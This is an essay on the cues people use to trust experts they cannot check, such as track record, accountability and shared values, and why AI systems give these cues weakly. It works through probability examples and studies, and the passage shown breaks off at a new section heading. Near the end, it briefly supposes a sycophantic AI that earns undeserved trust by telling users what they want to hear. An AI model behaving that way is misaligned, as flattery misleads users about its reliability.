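# The trust signals that human experts give and AI systems lack

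## How people judge experts they cannot check

Trust cues are the observable features of a source or its message that people use to judge how far to believe it. They matter most when people cannot check the claim themselves. A patient who cannot tell whether a diagnosis is right can still ask whether the doctor has been right before (track record), would suffer for a careless or false answer (social accountability), and wants what the patient wants (shared values). AI systems now answer many questions that people used to take to human experts, but they give these three cues weakly, in altered form, or not at all. As a result, people's trust in an AI system can fail to match its accuracy.

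Suppose a patient with an irregular heartbeat sees two cardiologists. Dr Adler says that his extra beats are harmless and need no treatment. Dr Brandt says that they are weakening his heart and advises a procedure to destroy the tissue that causes them. Both doctors are well qualified, and both show him the same tracing, which he cannot read. He has to decide within weeks, which is too little time to learn enough cardiology to judge their advice himself.

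*Epistemic Dependence* (1985), by the philosopher John Hardwig, examines beliefs that people hold without having the evidence themselves. One of his own was the diagnosis of his irregular heartbeat. In such cases, B has good reasons to believe that an expert, A, has good reasons to believe a claim. B's reasons are about A, not about the claim itself. Hardwig held that B's belief can be rational even if B has not done the inquiry, could not do it, and does not understand its results. Otherwise, he argued, people would become less rational as their culture learned more, because nobody can master more than a small part of what it knows. Experts also depend on other experts outside their own specialty. Hardwig described a particle physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom would not have known how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in it.

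Hardwig gave less guidance for cases where experts disagree. He argued that the patient should not make his own diagnosis, even after some reading. The patient can ask other doctors which cardiologist is better, but then he depends on more experts. If he cannot rank the two, he must suspend belief or choose on some basis that is not rational. Hardwig did allow laypeople one kind of objection, to the expert as a person. They can object that she has a stake in the outcome, is lying, or is covering for her colleagues. Such objections count for more from a layperson than from a fellow expert, because a fellow expert can test the argument itself and will discover the bias.

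### Goldman's five sources of evidence

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, thought that Hardwig had given up too early. He defined a novice as someone who has no opinions in the expert's field, or none they would rely on to settle a dispute. A novice may lack the expert's reasons but still have their own reasons for thinking that one expert's case is better than a rival's. Goldman listed five sources of such reasons: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals and credentials, interests and biases, and track records.

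The patient might begin by hearing the two doctors argue. Most of what they say will be esoteric, Goldman's word for statements whose truth a novice cannot judge, and the patient cannot tell how well the evidence supports their conclusions either. But if Dr Brandt has a reply to every point Dr Adler makes, and Dr Adler never has a reply to Dr Brandt's, the patient may infer that Dr Brandt knows more, even without being able to judge the replies. Goldman gave less weight to quick and smooth answers, since coaching can produce them. The philosopher Thomas Grundmann, in a chapter also called *Experts*, doubts that any of these signs helps a novice much. A quack may raise objections and answer questions as well as a competent doctor, and a listener who could tell which objections were good would hardly be a novice.

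Suppose next that eight more cardiologists side with Dr Brandt. Whether that should move the patient depends on how they came to agree with her, and here Goldman used some simple probability. Let H be the claim that the patient needs the procedure. The weight of Dr Brandt's opinion is the ratio

P(Brandt believes H, if H is true) ÷ P(Brandt believes H, if H is false).

A colleague's agreement multiplies that ratio by a further one:

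P(colleague agrees with Brandt, if H is true) ÷ P(colleague agrees with Brandt, if H is false).

A colleague who believes whatever Dr Brandt believes will agree with her whether she is right or wrong, so the further ratio is 1 and his agreement adds no evidence. The same is true of a colleague who follows her only 80% of the time, provided he does so equally often when she is right and when she is wrong. If Dr Brandt would reach her view in 80% of the cases where it is true and 20% of those where it is false, a patient who began at even odds should be 80% confident after hearing it. Agreement from eight followers would leave that figure at 80%, while agreement from one equally good colleague who judged the case independently would raise it to about 94%.

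Goldman's own example of agreement without independence was a guru whose disciples repeat him. Scientists criticise one another, so a novice has some reason to expect them to be at least partly independent and to treat near-unanimity among them as evidence. A modest majority is much weaker evidence, since the smaller camp may contain the more reliable and more independent judges. Grundmann adds that this reasoning is circular, because only agreement among experts counts, so the patient must already know who the experts are. He proposes that the patient treat membership of the scientific community as a sign of minimal expertise, as long as nothing suggests that the community is breaking its own rules, and then follow the consensus, which means trusting an institution.

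Goldman treated credentials as another form of agreement among experts, because a medical degree records that established doctors were satisfied with what a candidate knew and could do. Credentials therefore have the same weaknesses as agreement. A whole profession can certify its members strictly and still know little, a point Goldman took from the psychologist Robyn Dawes's critique of mental health practice. An expert can also become unreliable after earning a credential. Grundmann mentions Peter Duesberg, a famous virologist who later denied that AIDS is a viral infection. And credentials don't help the patient choose between his two doctors, because both have them.

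He may get further by asking who gains. If Dr Brandt earns a fee for each procedure and Dr Adler earns nothing from either choice, he can understand that difference without knowing any cardiology. Goldman thought information about interests was often among the easiest for a novice to obtain. He cited a 1999 study in which Mark Friedberg and colleagues compared published reports on new cancer drugs. Unfavourable conclusions appeared in 38% of the studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations and 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. The gap is wide enough to justify caution, though it does not by itself prove distortion, since companies may fund studies of drugs that they already expect to do well. Interests can also bias the judgement of an expert who is being honest. A bias that a whole field shares is harder to detect. Interventional cardiologists might all overrate procedures, and then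 neither comparing the two doctors nor polling their colleagues would reveal it.

Goldman suggested that track record may be the best of the five sources. He argued that someone who knows no cardiology can still learn whether a cardiologist's past answers were right, because a statement that a novice cannot check at one time may become checkable later. Hardly anyone in 2001 could say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on the day itself anyone in the street there will know. Similarly, a layperson cannot say beforehand which repair or treatment will work, but can often see afterwards that it did. A doctor who repeatedly picks the right drug from among thousands is not guessing. Once novices have verified a few experts this way, they have some grounds for trusting the people whom those experts train and recommend, so they can also give weight to credentials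 and consensus that trace back to successes someone could see.

Still, outsiders often cannot check an expert's track record. Goldman conceded that a juror cannot collect the records of two expert witnesses. Grundmann notes that history, mathematics and philosophy offer few predictions to check, and that many scientific predictions come true only in laboratories, in terms that outsiders cannot follow. And if the heart patient has the procedure and recovers, he will not learn whether he would have recovered without it.

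### Honesty and responsibility

Goldman's list is mostly about whether an expert knows the subject. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson (2011), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, gave equal attention to how an expert behaves. She argued that laypeople need to assess expertise, honesty and epistemic responsibility, and then check whether the experts who pass agree. She ranked expertise from laypeople, through scientists in other fields, up to active researchers and the leaders of the field. Her signs of dishonesty include conflicts of interest, faked data, quotations out of context and persistent misrepresentation of opponents.

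Anderson's more original addition is epistemic responsibility, which means answering to other inquirers by giving them one's data and methods, submitting work to their review, and responding when they object. An expert who refuses to do this may be right, but outsiders have no reason to think that her claims rest on a fair weighing of the evidence. Anderson argued that a layperson can detect some failures of this kind without judging the science. In her example, someone who rejects evolution says that there are no transitional fossils. A palaeontologist describes a series of fossils leading from a four-legged land animal to modern whales. The denier just repeats his claim, which Anderson calls dialogic irrationality. If he had replied that two of the animals were reptiles, he would have been wrong, but he would have addressed the palaeontologist's evidence. Because this test only identifies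 people who do not answer their critics at all, it avoids part of Grundmann's objection to judging debates, but it also misses quacks who answer fluently.

Critics have asked whether novices can apply such tests. In *Judging Expert Trustworthiness* (2022), Matthew Bennett agrees that few laypeople will read the surveys of published research that Anderson recommends for finding a consensus, and that credentials are little help when eminent scientists from different disciplines disagree. He is less worried that novices do not know the norms of scientific debate, since those willing to do a little research can learn enough to improve. Anderson showed that a basic web search on climate change was enough to apply her criteria. It led, for instance, to a survey in which 97% of actively publishing climatologists agreed that human activity contributes significantly to warming. Yet many people did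 not use the means they had to judge the experts well. The share of Americans who believed that human activity had caused global warming fell from 61% in 2007 to 50% in 2010.

### How people screen what they hear

Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) proposed in *Epistemic Vigilance* that humans have a set of mental mechanisms for screening what others tell them for signs of error or deceit. They argue that other people are mistaken about as often as we are and know things we do not, so relying on their competence would usually benefit us. But a speaker wants to produce some effect in the listener, and sometimes a falsehood does that better than the truth. If listeners had no defence against this, listening would stop being worthwhile. On this account, vigilance makes trust possible. They compare it to a crowded street, where people walk at ease among strangers because everyone keeps some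 watch on where the others are going.

Some psychologists have held the opposite view, that people believe first and examine later. Daniel Gilbert and colleagues showed participants statements about the meanings of supposed Hopi words, each followed by a signal that it was true or false, and distracted some participants while they took in the signal. As Gilbert had predicted, distraction made people remember false statements as true. Sperber and colleagues reply that participants had no reason to care what the words meant. They point to later experiments in which the automatic acceptance disappeared for statements whose falsity would matter to a listener, such as one about whether a certain man is a good father.

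People can be vigilant about the content of a message or about its source. They check content against what they already believe about the subject. This is of little use to the heart patient, who believes almost nothing about extra heartbeats, so he has to rely almost entirely on judging the source. Sperber and colleagues say that a reliable informant must be competent and benevolent, meaning that she has true information and intends to share it. Competence and benevolence can both vary with the topic and the audience. For example, someone may be trustworthy about Japanese prints in general but less so when selling one of her own.

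Judging that finely takes effort, and people often settle for a general impression. In a 2006 experiment by Janine Willis and Alexander Todorov, participants judged faces either after a tenth of a second or with no time limit, and the two sets of trustworthiness ratings correlated at 0.73. The result shows how quickly people form such judgements but not whether they are right. Research on lying gives reason to doubt that they are, since even trained people do badly at detecting lies from a speaker's manner. Professional certification, peer review and cross-examination do some of the screening that individuals do poorly.

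Children start to assess speakers and their claims at an early age. In the studies that Sperber and colleagues review, infants of 16 months notice when a speaker uses a familiar word wrongly, and two-year-olds often correct statements that they think are false. Three-year-olds prefer informants who have been accurate and those who mean well, and they consider what others have told them about an informant's character. By four, children can predict that a dishonest informant will give false information, even though such informants usually present themselves as kind and competent. In experiments adapted from Solomon Asch's studies of conformity, the experimenters' confederates made a series of false judgements about something that three-year-olds could see, and most of the children trusted what they saw.

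Adults seem to look for much the same things that philosophers recommend. Pérez-González and Jiménez-Buedo (2023), in *Non experts*, compare Goldman's list with the mechanisms that the psychologist Hugo Mercier drew from a large body of research on how people assess messages. People give more credence to sources that have been right before, to views that the majority holds, and to speakers whose incentives match their own, which correspond closely to Goldman's track record, agreement and interests. The evidence is indirect, however. Pérez-González and Jiménez-Buedo point out that nobody has systematically studied how novices choose experts, and that novices differ a good deal in how well they judge.

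### Ability, benevolence and integrity

Researchers studying trust at work made a similar division. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party. They distinguished it from perceived trustworthiness, which has three parts in their model. Ability is competence in the matter at hand. Benevolence is the disposition to act in the truster's interest. Integrity is adherence to principles the truster finds acceptable.

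Hendriks, Kienhues and Bromme (2015), in *Measuring Laypeople's Trust in Experts in a Digital Age*, adapted the division to experts whom people meet online. They wanted to measure epistemic trust, which means accepting what a source says without checking it because one believes the source is competent and honest. Their questionnaire covers expertise, integrity (which for a scientist includes keeping to scientific standards) and benevolence. In *Equivalent user experience and improved community augmented meta-analyses knowledge*, researchers later used it to have readers rate scientists on 14 pairs of adjectives, six for expertise and four for each of the other two. Hendriks and colleagues ran factor analyses, which find the answers that rise and fall together, on samples of 237 and 345 people, and the answers fell into the three expected groups. In an experiment with 137 more people, ratings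 on all three shifted when the researchers changed the description of the source. Laypeople evidently judge experts on more than one scale, and can think that a doctor knows her subject but doubt that she has their interests at heart.

That doubt matters most when an expert gives advice. Bennett distinguishes believing what an expert says from believing one should do what she recommends. The heart patient might accept everything Dr Brandt tells him about the risks and still wonder whether she has understood that he minds a long recovery more than a small chance of later trouble. To follow her recommendation, he needs some assurance that it serves what he cares about. Values also affect whom people count as an expert. Anderson reports an experiment by Dan Kahan and colleagues in which participants saw a photograph and the strong academic credentials of a supposed climate author. When the author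 called global warming a high risk, 89% of people with egalitarian and communitarian values considered him a trustworthy and knowledgeable expert, compared with 23% of those with hierarchical and individualist values. When he called the risk low, the figures were 51% and 86%.

Whatever their accuracy as guides, then, the things that people look for in an adviser fall largely under three cues.

| Cue | What it helps a listener estimate | Related ideas |
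|---|---|---|
| Track record | Whether the adviser knows the subject | Past success in Goldman; ability in Mayer and colleagues; expertise in Hendriks and colleagues |
| Social accountability | Whether the adviser is careful and truthful | Honesty and epistemic responsibility in Anderson; integrity in Mayer and colleagues |
| Shared values | Whether the adviser wants what is good for the listener | Interests and biases in Goldman; benevolence in Mayer and colleagues |

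The fit is loose in places. Integrity is a trait of character, while accountability depends on the adviser's circumstances: being identifiable, answering to others and having something to lose. Even a doctor of middling character has a reason to be careful if she could lose her licence. Sperber and colleagues similarly argue that misleading people one will meet again can damage one's reputation enough to outweigh the gain in the long run. Agreement and credentials have no row of their own because they pass on other experts' judgements, which are only as trustworthy as those experts' track record, accountability and values.

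Trust is more than reliance. A patient relies on a heart monitor when he acts on its reading because he expects it to be right. If the monitor is faulty, he has not been betrayed. He trusts his doctor when he relies on her and also believes she owes him care and honesty. Philosophers dispute how much this belief matters when he only wants a correct answer.

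## What makes a trust cue informative

Goldman's formula for the weight of a colleague's agreement works for any trust cue, whether it is a medical degree, a hesitation or a firm tone of voice. A cue's value depends on how much likelier it is when the source is right than when the source is wrong:

likelihood ratio = P(cue, if the source is right) ÷ P(cue, if the source is wrong).

If the ratio is 1, the cue is equally common in both cases and the listener learns nothing from it. A ratio above 1 should make the listener more confident, and a ratio below 1 less. Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. It is simplest in odds, meaning the chance that the source is right divided by the chance that it is wrong, so that 80% confidence is odds of 4 to 1:

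posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

The prior odds are the listener's odds before noticing the cue, and the posterior odds are those afterwards.

### An adviser who hesitates and one who never does

In an invented example, a human adviser answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. She hesitates on 15 of her 20 wrong answers but on only 8 of her 80 right ones. An AI adviser gets 90 of the same 100 questions right and answers all 100 with equal fluency.

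| Answers | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human, without hesitation | 72 | 5 | 93.5% |
| Human, with hesitation | 8 | 15 | 34.8% |
| AI, always fluent | 90 | 10 | 90% |

The human answers without hesitation in 90% of the cases where she is right and 25% of those where she is wrong, a likelihood ratio of 3.6. An answer without hesitation therefore raises the odds that she is right from 4:1 to 14.4:1, or 93.5%. When she hesitates, the ratio is about 0.13 and the odds fall to roughly 1:2. The AI's fluency has a ratio of 1, so a listener who starts out 90% confident in its answer stays at 90%.

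Now suppose the listener can replace 23 of the adviser's answers with second opinions that are each right 90% of the time. With the human, he replaces the 23 hesitant answers. He keeps the 72 right answers that she gave without hesitating and can expect 20.7 of the second opinions to be right, for a total of 92.7. With the AI, he can't tell which answers to replace, so he picks 23 at random. Those answers were already right 90% of the time, so his expected total stays at 90, which is lower than with the human even though the AI is more accurate.

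An informative trust cue helps a listener discriminate, which means trusting a source more on the answers it gets right than on those it gets wrong. If a human is right 80% of the time and an AI 90% of the time, a listener who expects those rates is perfectly calibrated for both. But he can discriminate only among the human's answers, because the AI's wrong answers look exactly like its right ones.

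The example assumes that second opinions are as good on hard questions as on easy ones, but a question that makes one expert hesitate may well trouble the next. If the second opinions were right on fewer than about 78% of the questions where the first expert hesitated, the listener would do better with the AI. The same is true if he had nobody else to ask and had to act on every answer, since the AI is right 90% of the time and the human 80%. Hesitation still helps someone who is free not to act. A heart patient who would accept an irreversible procedure only if he were at least 92% sure could act on the human's unhesitating advice, but never on the AI's.

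Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, produced a similar reversal with real people. They showed 110 participants three-second animations of coloured dots and asked which of four colours was the most common. Each participant answered, saw an AI assistant's answer with a confidence score, and could then revise. Li and Steyvers measured how informative the scores were by the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Scores that carry no information come out at 0.5 and perfect ones at 1. (The invented human adviser's hesitation would come out at about 0.83, counting ties as half.)

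Four of the assistants were right 66% of the time. When the informativeness of their scores was 0.5, 0.76, 0.89 and 0.99, participants' final accuracy was 67%, 69%, 73% and 78%, respectively. A fifth assistant was right only 55% of the time, no better than the participants' own average before advice, but its scores had an informativeness of 0.99 and participants also reached 78% with its help. Participants saw the correct answer after each of 100 trials, which patients rarely do, so they could learn how informative the scores were.

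Li and Steyvers also worked out that an ideal listener should follow an adviser whenever the posterior odds on the adviser's answer are better than the odds on the listener's own. Someone who is only guessing should therefore always follow the adviser, and in that case only the adviser's accuracy matters. This means that informative confidence helps people who have some knowledge of their own or somebody else to consult, but does little for a novice who has neither.

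Calibration is usually the easier of the two to repair. If an AI system's confidence scores run too high, its developers can often rescale them afterwards. But rescaling leaves the order of the answers unchanged, so a wrong answer that ranked above a right one stays above it. Improving the order typically means changing the model's design or training. Across variants of several older language models, Li and Steyvers found that accuracy on a reading test correlated at 0.84 with the informativeness of the models' confidence. They computed that confidence from the probabilities the models gave to possible answers, which people chatting with an AI system do not normally see. An AI system may therefore hold information about its own reliability that is missing from the text it produces.

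### Why some cues stay informative

People have a reason to fake any cue that wins trust, and each successful fake lowers the cue's likelihood ratio. Suppose the human adviser takes a course in public speaking and stops hesitating on ten of the fifteen wrong answers where she used to hesitate. She is right as often as before, but the ratio for an unhesitating answer drops from 3.6 to 1.2, and the share of such answers that are right from 93.5% to 83%. A cue stays informative if it is too difficult or expensive to fake, if other people punish those who fake it, or if competence itself produces it.

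Animal signals can be honest without handicapping the animals that produce them. Amotz Zahavi's handicap principle, proposed in 1975, holds that the handicap is what makes signals honest, which is wrong as a general rule. Penn and Számadó (2019), in *The Handicap Principle*, reviewed how the idea became widely accepted despite its errors. Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023), in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, then modelled animals that signal their quality to get a resource from a receiver, such as a mate. They looked for the conditions under which the signaller does best by asking for exactly the amount that the receiver does best by giving. Those conditions did not depend on how much an honest signal handicaps the signaller, so the signal could harm the animal, have no effect on it, or even benefit it. Signals stayed honest because of the trade-off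 between the gain from a bigger signal and its other effects on the signaller.

The same distinction applies to doctors. Dr Brandt loses nothing by stating her true complication rate, yet her statement is informative if a false one could end her career. An expensive office is weak evidence of her skill if a bad cardiologist with the same income could rent it too. A medical degree is a good cue mainly because it is much harder to get for people who cannot learn medicine, rather than because medical school is expensive.

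Punishment after the event can also make a cue informative. An adviser can sound certain when she is not, but if her listeners find out and stop consulting her, she loses more than she gains. This works only if listeners can later tell that she was wrong and know whom to blame.

Some cues need no enforcement because they are by-products of knowing or not knowing the answer. For example, someone who has to search her memory takes longer to reply. *The sound of accurate recognition memory decisions* (2025) found that how fast people spoke and how soon they began predicted whether their memory was right, even after accounting for their stated confidence. Goupil and Aucouturier (2021), in *Distinct signatures of subjective confidence and objective accuracy in speech prosody*, found that the loudness, length and intonation of speech carried traces of accuracy beyond what the speakers themselves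 knew. A computer could use these traces to pick out accurate answers with a success rate of at most 60%, so real voices seem to reveal much less than the adviser's does in the example.

Listeners can also misread trust cues. Goupil, Ponsot and colleagues (2021) found in *Listeners' perceptions of the certainty and honesty of a speaker* that people judge a speaker's certainty and honesty from the same pattern of sound. An honest doctor who is unsure may therefore seem dishonest.

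When a cue is easy to fake, it can become less informative even about people who use it honestly. *Discerning Authorship in Online Health Communities* (2026) examined how people judge whether a human or an AI wrote a piece of health advice. It found that participants relied on features such as grammar and apparent personal touches, which were poor guides. It warns that as AI-generated advice with these features spreads, they may become less reliable in advice that people wrote themselves. Readers would then place less trust in a patient's sincere account of her own illness.

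### From a good cue to a sound judgement

A high likelihood ratio does not help a listener who never sees the cue or misreads it. Schlicker, Baum and colleagues (2025), in *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?*, set out the steps in their Trustworthiness Assessment Model. They adapted it from psychological theories of how people judge one another's personalities, which nobody can observe directly either. In the model, a system has an actual trustworthiness, which users cannot see, and a perceived trustworthiness, which they infer from cues. How closely the two match depends on four things:

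- **Relevance**: how strongly the cue goes with actual trustworthiness. A system's test results are more relevant than the popularity of its brand.
- **Availability**: whether the user can get at the cue. The quality of the training data may be highly relevant, but users seldom have access to it.
- **Detection**: whether the user notices it. A user in a hurry may overlook a warning behind a faint link.
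- **Utilisation**: whether the user interprets it correctly and gives it the right weight. Laypeople tend to put more weight on a few experiences of their own than on large-scale tests.

The likelihood ratio measures only relevance. Schlicker and colleagues point out that human-likeness may have no relevance, because designers can make any system seem human, however well it works. Yet people often rely on this cue, and they tend to trust human-like systems more.

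Actual trustworthiness in this model also depends on who is relying on the system, because people set different standards. A system that is right 85% of the time may be good enough for a novice who does worse alone, while an expert might demand 95%. Even for two patients with the same standard, the system's accuracy can differ. In a hypothetical case from Schlicker and colleagues, a program recognises melanoma with 95% accuracy on light skin and 80% on dark skin, so a single published accuracy figure would mislead patients in both groups.

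In *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems*, Liao and Sundar (2022) ask which cues the makers of an AI system should show. They call a cue warranted if the makers use it truthfully, if it reflects something that makes the system trustworthy, and if it leads the intended users to trust the system about as much as it deserves. One can test the last condition by making the system better or worse and seeing whether users' trust changes to match. Explanations of an AI's output often fail this condition. A sound explanation is relevant to whether the system is trustworthy, but people may take its presence alone as a sign of competence without examining what it says.

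To discourage deception, Liao and Sundar recommend what they call expensive cues, such as thorough documentation, a history of audits, and certification by an established board. They took the idea from Zahavi, so Számadó and colleagues' correction applies to it. Documentation that costs a million dollars will not separate good systems from bad if the makers of both can afford it. An audit by a competent, honest auditor works better because a bad system is more likely to fail it, however much its makers spend. Liao and Sundar worry that expensive cues would push out small companies, and a small company with a good system would then look no better than one with a bad system.

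### The argument from cues

These ideas make it possible to state the main argument for thinking that trust in AI will come apart from its accuracy:

1. People fit their trust to a source's reliability by means of trust cues.
2. Those cues are informative because of facts about human speakers: competence shows in how they talk, faking is hard for them, and they suffer when others catch them out.
3. Those facts do not hold for AI systems.
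4. So people's trust will not follow the reliability of AI systems, however high that reliability is.

People may trust AI too much if its fluency persuades them, and they may also trust a good system and a poor one equally, so the conclusion does not imply that they will trust AI too little. It also does not imply that AI is unreliable. In the invented example, the AI was right more often than the human, but people could not tell from its answers which ones were wrong.

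The argument assumes that people have no other way to match their trust to a source's reliability, but sometimes they do. A programmer can run the code that an AI system wrote, and a traveller can see whether its directions lead to the station. The argument is strongest under opaque dependence, where people lack the expertise or access to check the work. It also assumes that cues work well when the source is human, and a good deal of evidence contradicts that.

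### How well cues work for human experts

Sperber and colleagues thought that the risk of deception, more than the risk of incompetence, might make vigilance indispensable. Yet people are bad at spotting lies. *Accuracy of deception judgments* (2006), a review by Bond and DePaulo, combined results from 24,483 people who tried to distinguish lies from truths without special aids or training. They were right 54% of the time, and accepted 61% of true statements and 53% of lies as truthful. The impression that someone is telling the truth thus has a likelihood ratio of about 1.15, which would raise a listener's estimate of the probability that the speaker is truthful from 50% to less than 54%.

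Lies are hard to detect largely because there are few relevant cues. *Research on Non-verbal Signs of Lies and Deceit* (2020) concludes that decades of work have found no reliable behavioural sign of lying, and that the popular theory that fleeting facial expressions reveal lies has no scientific support. But people also neglect evidence they do have. *Poor lie detection related to an under-reliance on statistical cues* (2024) found that participants were better at detecting another person's lies when they gave more weight to how likely that person's claims were. Relying on their own behaviour as a guide did not help.

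Competence is also hard to see. The philosopher Joseph Shieber (2023), in *An Idle and Most False Imposition*, cites experiments in which people who knew nothing about the candidates for an election rated their competence from photographs. Adults and even children picked the winners more than 70% of the time, although faces do not reveal intelligence. He concludes that people are vigilant about status rather than truth. They seem to judge status well. In one study, people estimated from candid photographs which of two employees ranked higher, and their estimates correlated with the facts at about 0.6 to 0.7.

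These results show that appearance and manner are poor cues, but not that people ignore better ones. People judging a photograph of a stranger don't know the stranger's history, and the children in Sperber and colleagues' review preferred informants who had been accurate before. Shieber discounts the studies of children because adults are so bad at judging honesty and competence, but the adults in his evidence mostly had only a face or a manner to go on. Status can also indicate competence. If a hospital promotes its best cardiologists, a patient who defers to the senior one is also choosing the better one, even if unintentionally.

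A track record avoids the weaknesses of faces and voices, but somebody has to keep it. Few viewers write down what a television pundit predicts and check it a year later. The pundit can make vague forecasts and mention only the ones that succeed. Her past accuracy would be a highly relevant cue, but it is rarely available.

In *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (*Erkenntnis*, 2024), the philosopher Neil Levy argues that Goldman's criteria are the right ones but that novices need expertise to apply them. For example, novices cannot easily judge whether experts are independent, because scientists constantly rely on one another's results and only someone who knows the field can say when they do so too much. So when a climate sceptic dismisses the consensus as groupthink, the novice cannot tell whether he is right. Experts' interests are just as hard for novices to assess,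 because the sceptic can point out that climate scientists depend on research grants.

Levy does not think that track records settle the matter either. A driver can tell that his new brakes work, but not whether the old ones needed replacing. Experts may also disagree about what happened. Some researchers linked the 2008 recession to more than 250,000 additional deaths from cancer, while others found that overall mortality tends to fall in a recession. Philosophers call it epistemic trespassing when an expert passes judgement in a field outside their competence. Levy thinks novices who try to decide such disputes for themselves are doing the same thing, and he expects them to be at least as unreliable as the experts who trespass.

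On Levy's account, people use the criteria to extend trust they already have. A patient who trusts universities trusts the doctors who hold their degrees. Someone who distrusts universities may check credentials just as carefully, but will look for ones that his own trusted sources endorse. Both reason sensibly from the trust they began with, but neither can use the criteria to discover that he trusted the wrong sources to begin with.

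Levy's argument is strongest for long-running public disputes, and he explains why these are unusual. When everyone can see a track record, people use it and the dispute ends, so the disputes that remain are those in which the cues have already failed. They are a poor sample of everyday dealings with experts, in which people keep or drop a plumber depending on whether the repairs hold.

### The institutions behind the cues

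A better defence of human cues is that some of them are informative even to people who are poor judges of character. A heart patient cannot assess a cardiologist's training, but a medical board can, and it can refuse the cardiologist a licence. The patient then only needs to check whether she has one. The licence has a high likelihood ratio because the board assesses training before granting it.

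Several of the critics come close to this view. Michaelian (2012), in *(Social) Metacognition and (Self-)Trust*, argues that people's monitoring of one another does not contribute significantly to the reliability of what they are told. Shieber, in his chapter *Socially Distributed Cognition and the Epistemology of Testimony* (2019), questions whether listeners must be good at assessing honesty and competence to learn from others, and focuses instead on the social networks through which knowledge passes. Levy notes that when towns grew and people began to buy from strangers, personal reputation no longer guaranteed quality, and regulations, trade associations and stock exchanges partly replaced it. He wants similar arrangements for information, so that the sources people can easily find and recognise are also the reliable ones. He admits that whoever ran them might abuse the power.

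Institutions can pass on errors as well as knowledge, so a patient's trust in his cardiologist is only as sound as the medical board's procedures. In the Trustworthiness Assessment Model, one person's assessment of a system becomes a cue for the next person. A careless certificate could therefore mislead thousands of users who never examine the system.

If visible cues are informative mainly because institutions tie them to experts' reliability, the first premise of the argument should say that people's trust follows reliability to the extent that institutions make this connection. The third premise then becomes less secure, because it needs more support than the fact that an AI system has no face, voice or career. Its defenders would have to show that no institution could test AI systems and publish results that users would notice and understand.

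Such an institution would still face the problem of the ten wrong answers. A licence or a test score describes the adviser and is the same for every answer she gives. From it, people can learn to expect an AI system to be right 90% of the time, which is calibration, but they cannot learn which answers to doubt. For that they need a cue that varies from one answer to the next, as the human adviser's hesitation did. A confidence score could be such a cue if it were as informative as the best ones in Li and Steyvers's experiment, and the institution would then have to test the scores as well as the answers.

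## Track record: learning from past answers

A track record can guide trust only if someone keeps the answers, the outcomes become known, and the listener connects the two. A weather forecaster easily meets these conditions because she publishes a chance of rain each evening, and by the next evening people in town know whether it rained. A chess player's record is even easier to judge, because every game has a result and a rating system turns the results into a number. An economist who advises a government on tax also leaves a written answer, but its effects may take years to appear, and by then a recession may have changed the same figures. In medicine, a doctor soon sees whether an injection has stopped an allergic reaction, but a cardiologist may never learn whether a patient needed a heart procedure.

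Fast feedback matters because a useful record has to be fairly long. Suppose a listener knows that an adviser is right either 80% or 60% of the time and thinks the two equally likely. Each right answer multiplies the odds on 80% by 80 ÷ 60, or 1.33, and each wrong answer multiplies them by 20 ÷ 40, or 0.5. The listener should be 71% confident in the 80% rate after eight right answers out of ten, and 99% confident after forty out of fifty. A daily forecaster produces fifty answers in seven weeks, while a consultant who makes one checkable recommendation a year would need fifty years. In this example, one wrong answer cancels between two and three right ones, so a listener who loses trust faster than he gains it may be reasoning well.

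### Learning about human advisers

Psychologists study how people use advice in judge-advisor experiments, where a participant answers a question, sees an adviser's answer and may then revise. Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, asked 30 students for the years of historical events, such as the opening of the Suez Canal, and then showed them other students' estimates. He measured how far they moved:

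weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate).

A weight of 0 means ignoring the advice and 1 means adopting it. Someone who first guessed 1905, saw the advice 1830 and settled on 1885 would have given it a weight of about 0.27, the average in the study. The canal opened in 1869, so the midpoint between the first guess and the advice would have been more accurate. The students earned a bonus for accuracy, yet 28 of the 30 gave advice an average weight below 0.5. Yaniv attributes this to people being able to recall their own reasons for an answer but not the adviser's.

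Those students saw a different adviser for each question, so no adviser built up a record. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, found that people form an opinion of an adviser quickly and revise it unevenly, so that a good reputation may be easier to lose than to gain. Their participants could also tell good advisers from poor ones without learning the correct answers, perhaps by using clues in the advice itself. For example, they could infer that an adviser who dated the signing of the US Constitution to 1450 knew little history, and that one who gave a very wide range of years was probably unsure.

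Pescetelli and Yeung (2020), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, proposed a more general way to learn without feedback. If a listener is sure of his own answer and the adviser disagrees, he has some reason to think the adviser is wrong. If he is unsure, the disagreement tells him less. The listener can therefore judge an adviser by how often they agree, giving more weight to the questions he feels sure about. For questions with two possible answers, suppose the listener is right with probability a, the adviser is right with probability b, and their errors are independent. Then

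agreement rate = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b).

A listener who is right 70% of the time will agree with an 80% accurate adviser on 62% of questions and with a 60% accurate one on 54%, so a 20-point gap in accuracy shrinks to an 8-point gap in agreement. On questions where he is right 95% of the time, the agreement rates are 77% and 59%, an 18-point gap. If he is only guessing, he will agree with each adviser half the time and learn nothing about either.

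Pescetelli and Yeung tested this with 46 people who judged which of two briefly displayed boxes contained more dots. Virtual advisers who were right 80% or 60% of the time then gave their opinions. Half of the participants heard a tone when their final answer was wrong, and the other half got no feedback on individual answers. The more accurate advisers had more influence in both groups. Feedback made no reliable difference, but with 23 people per group, the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

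The method failed when advisers shared the participants' errors. In a second experiment, people without feedback gave higher competence ratings to advisers who agreed with them more often, and did not rate accurate advisers above inaccurate ones. Accuracy still had a small effect on whose advice they followed. In a third experiment, all the advisers were equally accurate and agreed with participants equally often overall. People without feedback favoured the adviser who tended to agree when they felt sure. People with feedback gave their highest ratings to the adviser who tended to agree when they were unsure, and who therefore gave them more new information. An AI system that tends to tell users what they want to hear, a tendency called sycophancy, could earn undeserved trust in the same way as the advisers who agreed more often.

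### When people follow a good record too soon

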